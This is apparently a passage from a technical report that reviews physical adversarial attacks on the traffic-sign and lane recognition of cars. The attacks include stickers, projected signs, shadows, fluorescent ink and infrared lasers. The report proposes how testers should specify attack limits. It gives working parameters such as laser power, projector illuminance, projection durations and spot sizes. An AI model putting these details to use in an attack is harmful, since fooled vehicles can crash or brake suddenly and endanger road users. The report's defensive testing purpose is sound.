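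Persistence is the share of an approach during which an attack must hold to succeed. A tester can measure it in frames, seconds or metres. In the running example, a car at 50 km/h covers the range from 80 to 39 metres in about three seconds, and its camera takes 89 frames. At constant speed the three shares are equal, but if the car slows down, its camera takes more frames per metre, so the requirement must specify the unit.

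How long an attack must keep working depends on the car's software. Many trackers start to follow an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drop it after a set number of consecutive misses. In their 2023 driving simulations, Wang and colleagues took these numbers from existing systems. Baidu Apollo, a full driving system, needs four detections to start and six misses to stop, while a tracker from a research paper needs four and 40. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, six misses last 0.2 seconds and 2.8 metres, and 40 last 1.3 seconds and 18.5 metres. An attack that hides a sign in every second frame succeeds in 50% of frames but never causes two misses in a row. Testers therefore learn more from the longest unbroken run of misses than from the share of frames missed.

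### Signs that stay in memory

Some cars go beyond tracking with the spatial memorisation described earlier, which keeps a detected sign until the car passes it. In Wang and colleagues' memory tests, three of the four production cars (Cars 2, 3 and 4) retained the sign for the full 60 seconds on every run, even when it had been visible for only one second. When they passed the spot where it had stood, they displayed the speed limit or, for Car 2's stop sign, cleared the symbol displayed until then. Car 1 no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds in any run.

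Only Cars 1 and 2 recognise stop signs, so the evidence that cars memorise them comes from one model. The shortest display lasted one second, which is 30 frames at 30 frames a second. The car may need anywhere from one to all 30 of those frames to store a sign.

### Every moment or any moment

In a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment at which the car could detect and store the real sign, and an appearing attack at only one. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. They divide the approach into *m* segments, each as long as the distance the car travels while it stores a sign:

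$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

Here *d* is the distance at which the car first detects a clean sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store the sign. If a hiding attack works in segment *j* with probability $h_j$, and an appearing attack with probability $a_j$, their chances over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

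If an approach has ten segments, a hiding attack that works in each with 90% probability succeeds on about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack that works in each with only 10% probability succeeds on about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To succeed on 90% of approaches, the hiding attack needs a probability of about 99% in every segment, and the appearing attack needs about 21%.

The formulas change which published attacks look dangerous. Wang and colleagues printed the stop-sign attacks of Zhao and colleagues and tested them on the detector they were computed for. The hiding attack worked in 87% of frames, about three times as often as the appearing attack, but the formulas give success rates per approach of 45% for hiding and 88% for appearing. Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern raised the success rate of an appearing attack by 22 percentage points per frame but by less than two points per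 approach.

These per-approach figures are calculated averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second. The average for the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues is 6.6%, but with the same measurements the formula gives about 20% at 35 mph if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and practically zero if it needs 0.05 seconds.

### Where independence fails

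Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an attack's success in one segment is independent of its success in the next. But the same print faces the same camera in nearly the same light, so a pattern that hides a sign at 50 metres will probably hide it at 48. Success in one segment can also make success in another less likely, as when a pattern that works at long range fails at short range on every approach. The table keeps the success rate per segment fixed and changes only how the ten segments are related.

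| Relation between the ten segments | Hiding attack, 90% in each | Appearing attack, 10% in each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 90% | 10% |
| On every approach, exactly one differs from the rest | 0% | 100% |

The success rate per segment therefore barely constrains the success rate per approach unless the tester also knows how the segments are related. The simplest way to measure the rate per approach is to drive the whole approach repeatedly and count how often the attack succeeds.

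Another weakness of the formulas is that they use the share of frames in a segment as the probability of success in that segment. Whether this is reasonable depends on the car's rule for storing a sign. Suppose a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each of the 89 frames. If a single detection is enough to store the sign, the attack succeeds on fewer than one approach in 10,000. If the car needs four consecutive detections, as Apollo's tracker does, the attack succeeds on about 99% of approaches.

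A laboratory can narrow this down without access to the software by repeating the memory test with shorter and shorter displays of a clean sign until the car no longer stores it. The test should also use a moving car, since a stationary one has a steadier view than it would have in traffic.

### Hiding attacks on four production cars

The road tests by Wang and colleagues are the best evidence on how well hiding attacks work against real cars. Attacks succeeded on only 6.67% of runs. The team tried six patterns on each of five sign functions, spread across four cars. Every car recognised the clean signs on all runs.

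| Function | Kept the sign for 60 seconds | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Published transfer rates did not predict which pattern would work. The two successes came from the attacks by Eykholt's group, with a published rate of 18.9%, and by Zhao and colleagues, with 46.1%. The third attack failed on every run, although its published rate was 89.8%, including a reported success against one commercial car.

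Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation is a major reason why so few patterns worked, but their table gives this limited support. Car 1 has no such memory and resisted all six patterns, while Car 2 has it and was the only car fooled by any pattern. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones could explain most of the failures just as well. Memory may still matter for attacks that fool the detector some of the time, but the two causes can't be separated with only four cars.

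The outcomes also suggest that independence is a poor assumption, since no combination gave mixed results over its three runs. The cars drove at 5 mph from roughly 50 metres away, so an approach lasted up to 22 seconds. If each second gave the car an independent chance to store the sign, a pattern would need about a 99% chance of preventing this each second to have an even chance of succeeding in all three runs. It seems more likely that two of the patterns consistently fooled Car 2's detector and the rest did not.

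The low speed probably made the tests harder for the attacker. At 35 mph the same 50 metres take 3.2 seconds. If a hiding attack had to succeed in every second of the approach, with an independent 90% chance each time, it would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The 28 failures are therefore weaker evidence that attacks would fail against a car at normal speed than they appear. The team chose 5 mph because it was the speed limit on the roof of the car park where they tested.

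They also tested only on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so the results don't extend to dusk, rain or headlights. With three runs per combination, the successes as well as the failures could be due to chance, since an attack that works on 70% of approaches succeeds three times in a row about a third of the time. The cars could not have got the signs from map data, because the team had just put them up on a roof.

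### False signs and the moment that counts

Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on two production cars from leading brands in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design posters that pass for graffiti or logos, and printed them 60 cm square. The car's software was meant to detect one as a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another as a warning sign for children crossing. They drove past each poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. An observer in the back seat watched the car's display, which showed the false sign on 97% of passes overall.

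The contrast with 6.67% fits the prediction that producing false signs is easier than hiding real ones. The comparison is confounded, though, because the posters are a newer design that also transferred well between research detectors. Older attacks that make false signs appear might have done worse on the same cars.

Detecting a fake stop sign also does not always make a car stop. Ma and colleagues ran their stop-sign poster and three older attacks in a driving simulator, ten times each. The car stopped every time for the new poster and never for the older ones. They attribute the difference to range. In outdoor video, Zhao and colleagues' poster worked only from about 15 metres, while the new one worked from 30. So in that simulator, a single detection was not enough unless it came early. The car may still have slowed on some of the runs not counted as stops, which could matter to the driver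 behind.

In *Dynamic Deception*, even repeated detections did not always make the car stop. Two pedestrians in the simulator CARLA each wore half of a pattern that resembles a stop sign to the car's software. When the pair stood still at the roadside, the car stopped in none of ten runs. When they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed and so stayed in view, it stopped in five. The software reported a stop sign slightly more often per run with the standing pair (25.8 times on average) than with the walking pair (22.3), so the number of detections did not decide the outcome. The paper attributes the difference to the steady stream of cues from the walkers, which slowed the car before it reached the junction.

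Ten runs is a small sample, and a plain picture of a red flower on the walkers' shirts also stopped the car in three runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how long an attack must last than about the effect of the computed pattern. It tested a single driving program, which uses a language model to interpret the scene. An attack on that kind of car has to last for seconds. A momentary attack is enough against some cars, but testers should not assume it is enough against all of them.

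### From missed frames to the stop line

Wang and colleagues' 2023 simulations of hiding attacks covered the whole chain from missed frames to the stop line. The published attacks never made the car cross the line, because they failed at the distances that matter for stopping. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Zhao and colleagues' attack hid the sign from one detector in more than half of all frames over the full range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker never lost it.

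The redesigned stickers raised the share of frames in which the detectors missed the sign from 27–34% to 57–85% on the stretch before the last braking point. The violation rate, the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line, rose from zero to about 70%, averaged over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. Computing the stickers for that stretch without weighting the sign sizes gave a violation rate of 28%, and weighting the sizes alone gave 20%.

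The finding that older attacks had no effect applies to stop signs. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector led the car to hit the pedestrian on 47% of runs before it was redesigned and 82% afterwards.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between missed frames and the car's behaviour as a central reason to test attacks on physical hardware with the control software running. The 2023 simulations also had no spatial memorisation, only a tracker that drops a sign after a few misses. At 35 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 made the simulated car run the sign every time. Under the memory formula, a rough guide, spatial memorisation would reduce this rate to 98% if storing a sign takes a second and 63% if it takes 0.05 seconds. At 30 mph, the simulated rate of 80% would fall to 74%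 or almost nothing, respectively. Neither study tested this attack on a production car, so these combined figures remain estimates.

### Limits per approach

A requirement should therefore state the highest failure rate allowed per approach. Setting a limit per frame requires assuming how the car combines frames, and the same failure rate per frame can be acceptable when an attack hides a real sign but far too high when it shows a false one. Suppose a car may fail on at most 5% of approaches, frames are independent, and the car stores a sign after one detection. It could miss a real sign in almost 97% of the 89 frames before the last braking point and still meet the requirement. A false sign stays in view for about 158 frames, from 80 metres away to about 7, and the car could report it in no more than 0.03% of them, or one in 3,000.

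Hiding and appearing attacks also need separate definitions of failure. The table uses invented rates.

| | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails if | it has not registered the real sign by the last braking point | it registers the false sign at any point before the sign leaves the view |
| Highest failure rate per approach | 5% | 1% |
| Also recorded | whether it stopped at the line | whether it braked, how hard and at what distance |

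The two rates should depend on the harm each failure can cause on the roads in question. Phantom braking may deserve the stricter limit on a motorway, while a missed stop sign may deserve it at a blind junction. Requiring more detections before a sign enters memory makes appearing attacks harder but hiding attacks easier, so the carmaker has to pass both tests with the same version of the software.

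Misclassification attacks need a separate rule, and Wang and colleagues note that it depends on how the car handles conflicting detections. If the car keeps the first detection, the attack must work at the far end of the approach. If later detections replace earlier ones, the car must still detect the false speed limit at the near end. A laboratory can determine which applies by swapping one clean sign for another during an approach.

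The car's memory of a sign can also carry over from one run to the next. A remembered real sign would make the next hiding attack seem to fail, and a remembered false sign would make the next appearing attack seem to succeed. Ma and colleagues moved the car away from the site after every pass and made sure its memory was clear before the next one.

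## Ambient light, shadows and projected images

Researchers tested sticker attacks on four production cars in ambient light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A printed patch reflects daylight just as the sign does, so its pattern stays visible, but daylight reduces the contrast of a projected pattern. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a projector that emits 2,000 lumens (the unit of total visible light output). Spread over one square metre, that light puts 2,000 lux on the surface, which is 7 to 8% of the daylight in the car tests but ten times the 200 lux at which another team tested fluorescent ink.

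Daylight is a test condition and the projector's light is a threat parameter, but the effect on the camera depends on the two together. A limit on projector brightness covers only one of them. So does a fixed limit on added light, such as the 500 lux in the earlier example, which would be overwhelming at dusk and invisible at noon. A better parameter is the ratio of added to ambient illuminance at the sign:

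$$r = \frac{E_{\text{on}} - E_{\text{off}}}{E_{\text{off}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{off}}$ and $E_{\text{on}}$ are the light-meter readings described earlier. $E_{\text{off}}$ is measured without the attacker's light, and $E_{\text{on}}$ is measured with that light showing plain white. For a shadow, $E_{\text{on}}$ is measured with the object casting it in place, and *r* is negative. At *r* = −1, no light reaches the sign.

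The ratio is less reliable at night. Most road signs have a surface that sends light back towards its source, so a car's headlights make a sign look much brighter to the car's own camera than a roadside projector does at the same illuminance. Also measuring the sign's brightness from the camera's position would show the difference.

### Exposure and tone mapping

A camera records a spot on the sign with a brightness of roughly

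$$I = k\,t\,\rho\,E_{\text{off}}\,(1 + r)$$

Here ρ is the share of light that the spot reflects, *t* is the exposure time and *k* is a constant of the camera. Automatic exposure shortens *t* as the scene gets brighter. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used to calibrate their projections used exposures of 33 milliseconds at 120 lux, 18 at 300 and 9 at 600. The product of light and time was the same at 300 and 600 lux and about a quarter lower at 120. The sign without a projection therefore has a similar brightness in the detector's input at all three levels, and mainly the factor 1 + *r* changes. In their experiments, 800 lux of projected white light made a spot 7.7 times as bright at 120 lux and 2.3 times as bright at 600.

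Cameras usually set exposure for the whole image. If a sign stands in shade at 2,000 lux while the road ahead is in full sun at 25,000 lux, an exposure suited to the road records the sign at less than a tenth of its normal brightness. Sensor noise can then hide a weak pattern on the sign.

High-dynamic-range capture reduces this problem. Besides merging several exposures, sensors can use several light-sensitive elements for each pixel, as Kühr and colleagues describe. The camera then compresses the result into fewer bits, a step called tone mapping, which changes the contrast. If a logarithmic curve fits a brightness range of a million to one into 256 levels, projected light with *r* = 0.08 raises a spot by one or two levels, compared with about ten for a mid-grey spot in an ordinary 8-bit image. At *r* = 6.7 the increase is 38 levels, while the ordinary image saturates to white. Manufacturers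 use their own curves, so a laboratory should test with the vehicle's own camera.

The ambient level still matters when *r* stays the same, because dim light lengthens the exposure. In the earlier example, a sign 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h blurred over about 2 pixels with a 10-millisecond exposure. With a 33-millisecond exposure, it blurs over almost 8 pixels. A test report should therefore give both the ratio and the ambient illuminance.

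### Patterns projected onto a stop sign

Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto a real stop sign 60 cm wide to hide it from two detectors and make two classifiers misread it. The projector stood 2 metres from the sign in a lecture theatre. They computed a new pattern for each model and light level, and filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The table shows the share of frames in which each model failed to recognise the stop sign.

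| Ambient light | Ratio *r* | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Classifier, German signs | Classifier, American signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14% | 48% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 18% | 0.4% | 7% | 57.5% |

The attack weakens quickly because a projector can only add light, so it cannot put a black bar on a sign as a sticker can. To make white lettering disappear, it has to brighten the red around the letters. If the red paint reflects a tenth as much green light as the white (an assumed figure), making them equally bright in green requires *r* = 9. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which light projected onto the face does not change.

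Transfer attacks need even darker conditions. The pattern computed on YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73% of frames at 120 lux, but in less than 4% at 300 lux.

A test needs several values of *r* because the darkest setting is not always the worst case. When the team retrained the classifier for German signs on attacked images, the same projections fooled it in 20% of frames at 120 lux but in 48% at 300 lux. The team did not compute new patterns against the retrained classifier, and an attacker who did might have fooled it more often at both light levels.

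The team also drove towards the sign outdoors shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. The attack succeeded in all frames against the two classifiers and in over 77% of frames against the two detectors. The car travelled at only 10 to 15 km/h, and the team measured from 18 metres to about 7 metres from the sign, whereas a car at 50 km/h has to start reacting at 39 metres. The phone recorded 240 frames a second, so each exposure lasted at most about 4 milliseconds. A car's camera would probably use a longer exposure at dusk, and the resulting blur might weaken the pattern. The low-beam headlights made no noticeable difference. The team expects high beams to weaken the attack but did not test them.

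By one calculation, a $3,200 projector could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and a $44,379 model could do so from 13 metres. These distances would help a carmaker set a combined limit on light level and projector distance.

### How long a projected sign must last

Projected light can also make a sign or a pedestrian appear where there is none. Such a projection may be very short, so a requirement needs a limit on its duration. The durations that matter depend on the vehicle's frame time and confirmation time. The frame time is the interval between consecutive camera frames, or 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. The confirmation time is how long the software has to keep detecting an object before it accepts it. The security company Kaspersky explains that carmakers set such a threshold to avoid false alarms, for example from dirt on the lens.

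Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, measured how long a speed limit sign must be projected for the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device, to detect it. They projected signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device detected signs shown for 100 milliseconds but not for less. It worked at distances of roughly 5 to 16 metres and did not detect signs less than 16 cm across. The team made 20 drives in each hour of the day. Every hour had some successful drives, but the success rate was highest in the evening and at night. The paper gives the hour, not the illuminance, so another laboratory can't convert the results into values of *r*.

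In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with Tesla's hardware 2.5 and hardware 3 driving computers. Sources disagree on how long an image must appear to affect each system. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a press article, gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye, and Kaspersky gives nearly the same figures. But according to the team's online summary, a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement stopped the Tesla. The team elsewhere describes a billboard test on hardware 3 with a sign lasting 500 milliseconds, so the 125-millisecond figure probably applies to the Mobileye.

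The 0.42 seconds is also not a minimum, because signs shown for less time may have worked some of the time. In that experiment, the team projected stop signs onto a screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla, and the car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The projector showed 24 frames a second, so the team could vary the duration only in steps of about 42 milliseconds.

The table converts the durations into frames and distance, assuming a camera that takes 30 frames a second with an exposure of 10 milliseconds.

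| Duration | System | Frames fully exposed to it | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Mobileye 630 PRO | 2 or 3 | 1.4 m |
| 125 ms | Mobileye 630 | 3 or 4 | 1.7 m |
| 416 ms | Tesla Model X | 12 or 13 | 5.8 m |

The number of frames that capture a projection depends on when it starts. Baidu Apollo's tracker needs four consecutive detections. A 125-millisecond sign would produce them about 45% of the time, and a sign lasting 143 milliseconds or more would always produce them. A laboratory should therefore repeat the test of each duration with different start times, as the team did by moving the sign to a different frame in each second of its test videos. Lovisotto and colleagues also found that their webcam needed a few frames to settle after a projected colour appeared, so the first frames of a short projection may not show its final colours.

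A hiding attack needs a much longer projection, about three seconds in the running example. The range of durations for appearing attacks should start at one frame time, since a newer car may confirm objects faster than the 2020 systems did. Long projections are easier to test but don't show where the threshold lies. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, for example, the projector keeps false lane lines on the track for an eight-second attack window.

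Additional sensors did not prevent these errors. In another of the team's tests, the Tesla with hardware 2.5 braked from 18 to 14 mph for a projected pedestrian, although it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and relies on the camera when its sensors disagree.

### Shadows on lanes and signs

In direct sun, an attacker can create a higher ratio by blocking light than by using most projectors. Suppose a road receives 25,000 lux in the sun and 5,000 in the shade. A sunlit gap in the shadow then has *r* = 4 relative to the shaded road around it. A projector would have to add 20,000 lux to the shaded road to match that ratio.

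*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes an attack in which sunlight passes through openings in a roadside canopy and forms bright stripes within its shadow, which lane-detection software mistakes for painted lines. The paper attributes the mistake to a common processing step that removes shadows from the image but tends to preserve bright areas inside them. In simulations with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the attack produced violation rates of up to 100% in two of three scenarios, a missed left turn and a head-on collision. On a real road, a car fitted with a Comma 3X, an aftermarket driver-assistance device, left its lane and hit a barrier. The crash shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not how often. Software that tracked lanes over time rejected 58.5% to 68% of the false lanes.

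The sun's height limits how far a shadow reaches and how sharp it is. According to the paper, a 5-metre canopy 10 metres above the ground casts a shadow about 15 metres long with the sun at 45 degrees and 62 metres long with it at 10 degrees. Because the sun is a disc about half a degree wide, the edges of a shadow blur with distance. With the sun at 45 degrees, light from an opening 10 metres up travels 14 metres to the road, and the edges blur over about 13 cm, roughly the width of a lane line. At 10 degrees, the light travels 58 metres and the blur exceeds half a metre. A very long shadow therefore cannot have narrow, sharp stripes at its far end.

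The stripes also move with the sun, by several metres an hour in this example. A tester should record the time and measure the light inside and outside the shadow before and after each run.

Evidence on shadows cast on signs is thinner. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) considers four light attacks, which use artificial shadows, infrared light, lasers and projectors. The paper reports that repairing the image of the sign before a recognition model classifies it raises average accuracy by up to 54.8%. That figure doesn't separate shadows from the other attacks, so it cannot help set a limit on *r*. For the 25,000 and 5,000 lux assumed above, a full shadow on a sign would have *r* = −0.8. Testers should cover values of *r* from 0 to −0.8, with shadows of different shapes.

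### Fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, painted signs with transparent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker can therefore switch the pattern on for one car, as with a projector, but has to reach the sign beforehand to apply the ink. The lamp stood 2 metres from the sign. The team ran public recognition models on video from a Tesla Model Y's dashcam, so the results do not show how Tesla's own software would respond. The table gives attack success rates per frame, with ranges across the models tested.

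| Ambient light | False sign appears | Real sign hidden | Sign misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98–99% | 88–92% | 99–100% |
| 1,000 lux | 88–95% | 65–69% | 92–94% |
| 3,000 lux | 83–90% | 26–31% | 75–84% |

The ink worked in brighter surroundings than the projected patterns did. At 1,000 lux, it still hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 69% of frames, while the projector did so in only 18% at 600 lux. Yuan and colleagues write that the false signs work "even in clear daylight", but their tests stopped at 3,000 lux, about a tenth of the light in the production-car tests. Given the slow decline in the first column, success in full sun is possible but not established.

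In tests at about 200 lux, one simple classifier misread the sign in over 91% of frames at every distance up to 20 metres. Another classifier's error rate fell to 70–77% at the farthest distances. Raising the car's speed from 0 to 15 km/h reduced the rate at which false signs appeared from 98% to 83% for YOLOv3 and from 91% to 77% for Faster R-CNN, but no test used normal road speeds.

Lux is the wrong unit for the lamp because it measures only visible light, and the lamp emits mainly ultraviolet. The lamp's reported electrical power, from 40 to 120 watts, does not measure its effect on the sign. A better limit would specify the ultraviolet irradiance on the sign, in watts per square metre, and the brightness of the ink with the lamp on and off. Dividing the change in brightness by the brightness with the lamp off gives a value comparable to *r*.

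The limit on patch area should also apply to the ink. The distance and lamp-power tests used a painted area with a 14 cm radius on a sign 60 cm wide, which would cover about 21% of the face of a stop sign that size. Sunlight also contains ultraviolet, so the tester should check whether the ink changes the result in full sun with the lamp off.

### Light levels for a test

The published experiments with measured light covered only 120 to 3,000 lux, and the table extends this range in both directions. The illuminance at dusk comes from Lovisotto and colleagues, and the values for a lit street and shade are assumptions. The third column gives the highest *r* if the requirement allows up to 2,000 lux of projected light.

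| Ambient light on the surface | Typical situation | Highest *r* | Attacks to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | Lit street at night | 200 | Projections, fluorescent ink, screens |
| 40 lux | Overcast dusk | 50 | Projections, fluorescent ink, screens |
| 400 lux | Clear sunrise or sunset | 5 | Projections, fluorescent ink, screens |
| 3,000 lux | Shade on a bright day | 0.7 | Projected signs, fluorescent ink, screens |
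| 25,000 lux | Direct sun | 0.08 | Shadows, fluorescent ink, screens |

Within each row, the tester should try several values of *r* up to the maximum. The tester must use the illuminance at the attacker's chosen surface, because an attacker can project a false sign onto a shaded wall even at noon.

Daylight rules out some combinations. Matching even the weakest projector result above (*r* = 1.3) in 25,000 lux of ambient light would take about 33,000 lux of added light, which the $44,379 projector could deliver only from about 2 metres away. A requirement can therefore leave out projected patterns on sunlit signs if it also sets a minimum projector distance. Shadow attacks that depend on direct sun need no tests under heavy cloud or at night. Digital billboards produce their own light and are bright enough to read in the sun, so they belong in every row.

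## Power, wavelength and timing of lasers and infrared emitters

Illuminance limits work for projectors but not for infrared emitters or the ultraviolet lamp. Research papers and product labels usually give an emitter's power in milliwatts instead, but power alone does not determine how much light reaches the camera.

### Irradiance instead of power

Irradiance is the optical power arriving on each square metre of a surface. A beam that leaves the emitter with width *a* and spreads at an angle of φ radians is about *a* + φ*D* wide at distance *D*. If the emitter's power *P* spreads evenly over that circle, the irradiance is

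$$E = \frac{4P}{\pi\,(a + \varphi D)^2}$$

Real laser beams are about twice as bright in the middle as on average. A spread of 1 milliradian (0.06 degrees) widens a beam by 5 cm over 50 metres. The table applies the formula at that distance to three 50 mW emitters whose beams start 3 mm wide and differ only in spread.

| Spread | Width of beam at 50 m | Irradiance at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 milliradians | 1.3 cm | 380 W/m² |
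| 1 milliradian | 5.3 cm | 23 W/m² |
| 10 milliradians | 50 cm | 0.25 W/m² |

A limit of 50 mW would allow all three beams, although the narrowest delivers 1,500 times the irradiance of the widest. A power limit can also exclude an attack that delivers little irradiance to the camera. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) compares its 26 mW laser with an earlier attack that needed a 30 W infrared lamp 12 metres from the camera. If the lamp's light spreads over 20 degrees (an assumed figure), it covers a circle 4.2 metres wide and gives about 2 W/m² at the lens, about a tenth of what the 50 mW laser with a 1 milliradian spread delivers from 50 metres.

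A requirement should therefore limit irradiance at the lens or on the sign, whichever the attacker lights up. A tester can measure it with an optical power meter behind an opening of known area. The limit also needs a wavelength band, because sensors and filters respond differently to different wavelengths. It needs a pulse duration and repetition rate as well, because cameras and lidars collect light only at certain moments.

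Limiting irradiance also makes the test safer. To reproduce 23 W/m² on a lens 2 cm across, a laboratory can use a widened beam of only about 7 mW on a bench, instead of a 50 mW beam across 50 metres of open track.

### What a camera records beyond red

Silicon image sensors respond to wavelengths up to about 1,000 nanometres (nm), while humans see up to roughly 760 nm. The sensor's colour filters let some infrared through, which appears in the picture as purple, magenta or orange, depending on the camera. Most cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared, but some carmakers leave it out to improve vision at night. Sato and colleagues believe that the cameras of Tesla's Model 3 lack this filter, and note that manufacturers seldom disclose such details.

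Whether the camera has an infrared-blocking filter matters more than any other property of the vehicle in an infrared test. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put an infrared display in front of a stop sign and photographed it with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter and correctly read every image taken with it. A carmaker that fits a filter could drop most infrared tests after checking that the filter works across the whole band, since filters start blocking at different wavelengths. However, the filter makes the camera's vision worse at night.

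Software can only partly replace the filter. A program by Kühr and colleagues looks for the false colours around a bright infrared source. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images and found 55% to 99% of attacks, depending on the test. A detector by Sato and colleagues found 96% of attacks but wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean images, which would mean about two false alarms a second at 30 frames a second. Both programs rely on the colours that one particular sensor produces.

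The most effective wavelength is hard to predict. Besides their main 780 nm laser, Sato and colleagues tried two others against a stop sign. The 830 nm laser needed 37 mW and the 980 nm laser needed 17 mW. The paper concludes that shorter wavelengths need less power against stop signs, but these two figures show the opposite. A tester should measure the car camera's response at several wavelengths before choosing one.

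### Infrared reflections on signs

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser on real aluminium signs, making a round spot that the camera recorded but people nearby could not see. For each recognition model, they searched for the spot position, size and power that worked best. The table shows three of their outdoor tests with a stationary camera, in which every trial succeeded. The values in the last column are calculated from the formula, assuming the light spreads evenly over the spot.

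| Sign | Ambient light | Laser power | Width of spot | Irradiance on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, night | 120 lux | 45 mW | 23 cm | 1.1 W/m² |
| Stop sign, day | 982 lux | 226 mW | 31 cm | 3.0 W/m² |
| Speed limit, day | 982 lux | 52 mW | 17.5 cm | 2.2 W/m² |

In daylight, the stop sign required more than four times as much power as the speed limit sign but only 1.4 times the irradiance. Most of the extra power went into a larger spot, so a requirement should limit the spot's area separately, as it does for patches. A 31 cm circular spot covers about 16% of a 76.2 cm stop sign and would exceed a 10% limit.

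The headline distance of 25 metres between laser and sign comes from a separate experiment, in which a laser at 26 mW fooled one classifier every time. With the same equipment, the success rate fell to zero beyond 25 metres. In the outdoor tests in the table, the laser was 3 metres from the sign at night and 1.5 metres by day.

The team also drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames and the stop sign in 80% to 100%. However, a hiding attack on a car travelling at 50 km/h already comes too late at 39 metres, much farther away than the 12 metres where these drives began. The daylight was also only about one twenty-fifth as bright as in the sticker tests on production cars.

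The team cropped the pictures to the sign by hand for the classifiers. Detectors that had to find the sign themselves gave more varied results. In an indoor test, YOLOv3 failed on the stop sign in every trial at 6 metres, the distance for which the team had computed the spot, and in no trial at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, failed at all four distances. A tester who computes the spot for one distance may therefore wrongly conclude that a detector is safe at the others.

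As a control, Sato and colleagues also aimed the laser at random parts of the signs. On the stop sign, random aiming never fooled three of the four models and fooled the fourth in 20% of trials. On the speed limit sign, it worked in 10% to 100% of trials. For white signs, much of the effect may come from having any bright spot on the sign, which an attacker can produce without computing anything.

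### An infrared display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues used infrared light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at 860 nm instead of a laser. The LEDs sit on a fast-spinning arm in front of the sign. A camera records them as a bright disc or pattern, but a person can see the sign through the spinning arm.

The team tested a display 30 cm across against two classifiers from 5 to 20 metres. The classifiers misread the stop sign in 41% to 100% of frames, depending on distance and pattern. They misread a 30 km/h speed limit sign in at most 17% of frames at 5 metres, but in 41% to 100% from 10 metres onwards. When the arm spun with the LEDs off, they read both signs correctly. The display therefore tends to work better at longer range, where a hiding attack needs to work. However, the tests stopped at 20 metres. In the transfer tests, one detector trained on everyday objects still recognised the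 stop sign in almost every frame, except with one pattern at 20 metres.

In a moving test, the team attached a 15 cm display to the speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames.

The camera records the whole pattern only if the arm completes a turn during one exposure, which takes 100 turns a second at an exposure of 10 milliseconds and 1,000 at 1 millisecond. Kühr and colleagues therefore rule out the attack in bright daylight and expect it at dawn or at night. A requirement can exclude such displays above the light level at which the car's camera drops below a stated exposure time, if the manufacturer discloses how the camera sets its exposure.

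The paper gives no optical power for the LEDs, so another laboratory could copy the display's size but not its brightness. Measuring irradiance at the lens from a stated distance, with the LEDs on and off, would fill this gap. The night tests are easier to reproduce because the team calibrated its two car headlights to the United Nations headlight regulation.

### Stripes from row-by-row readout

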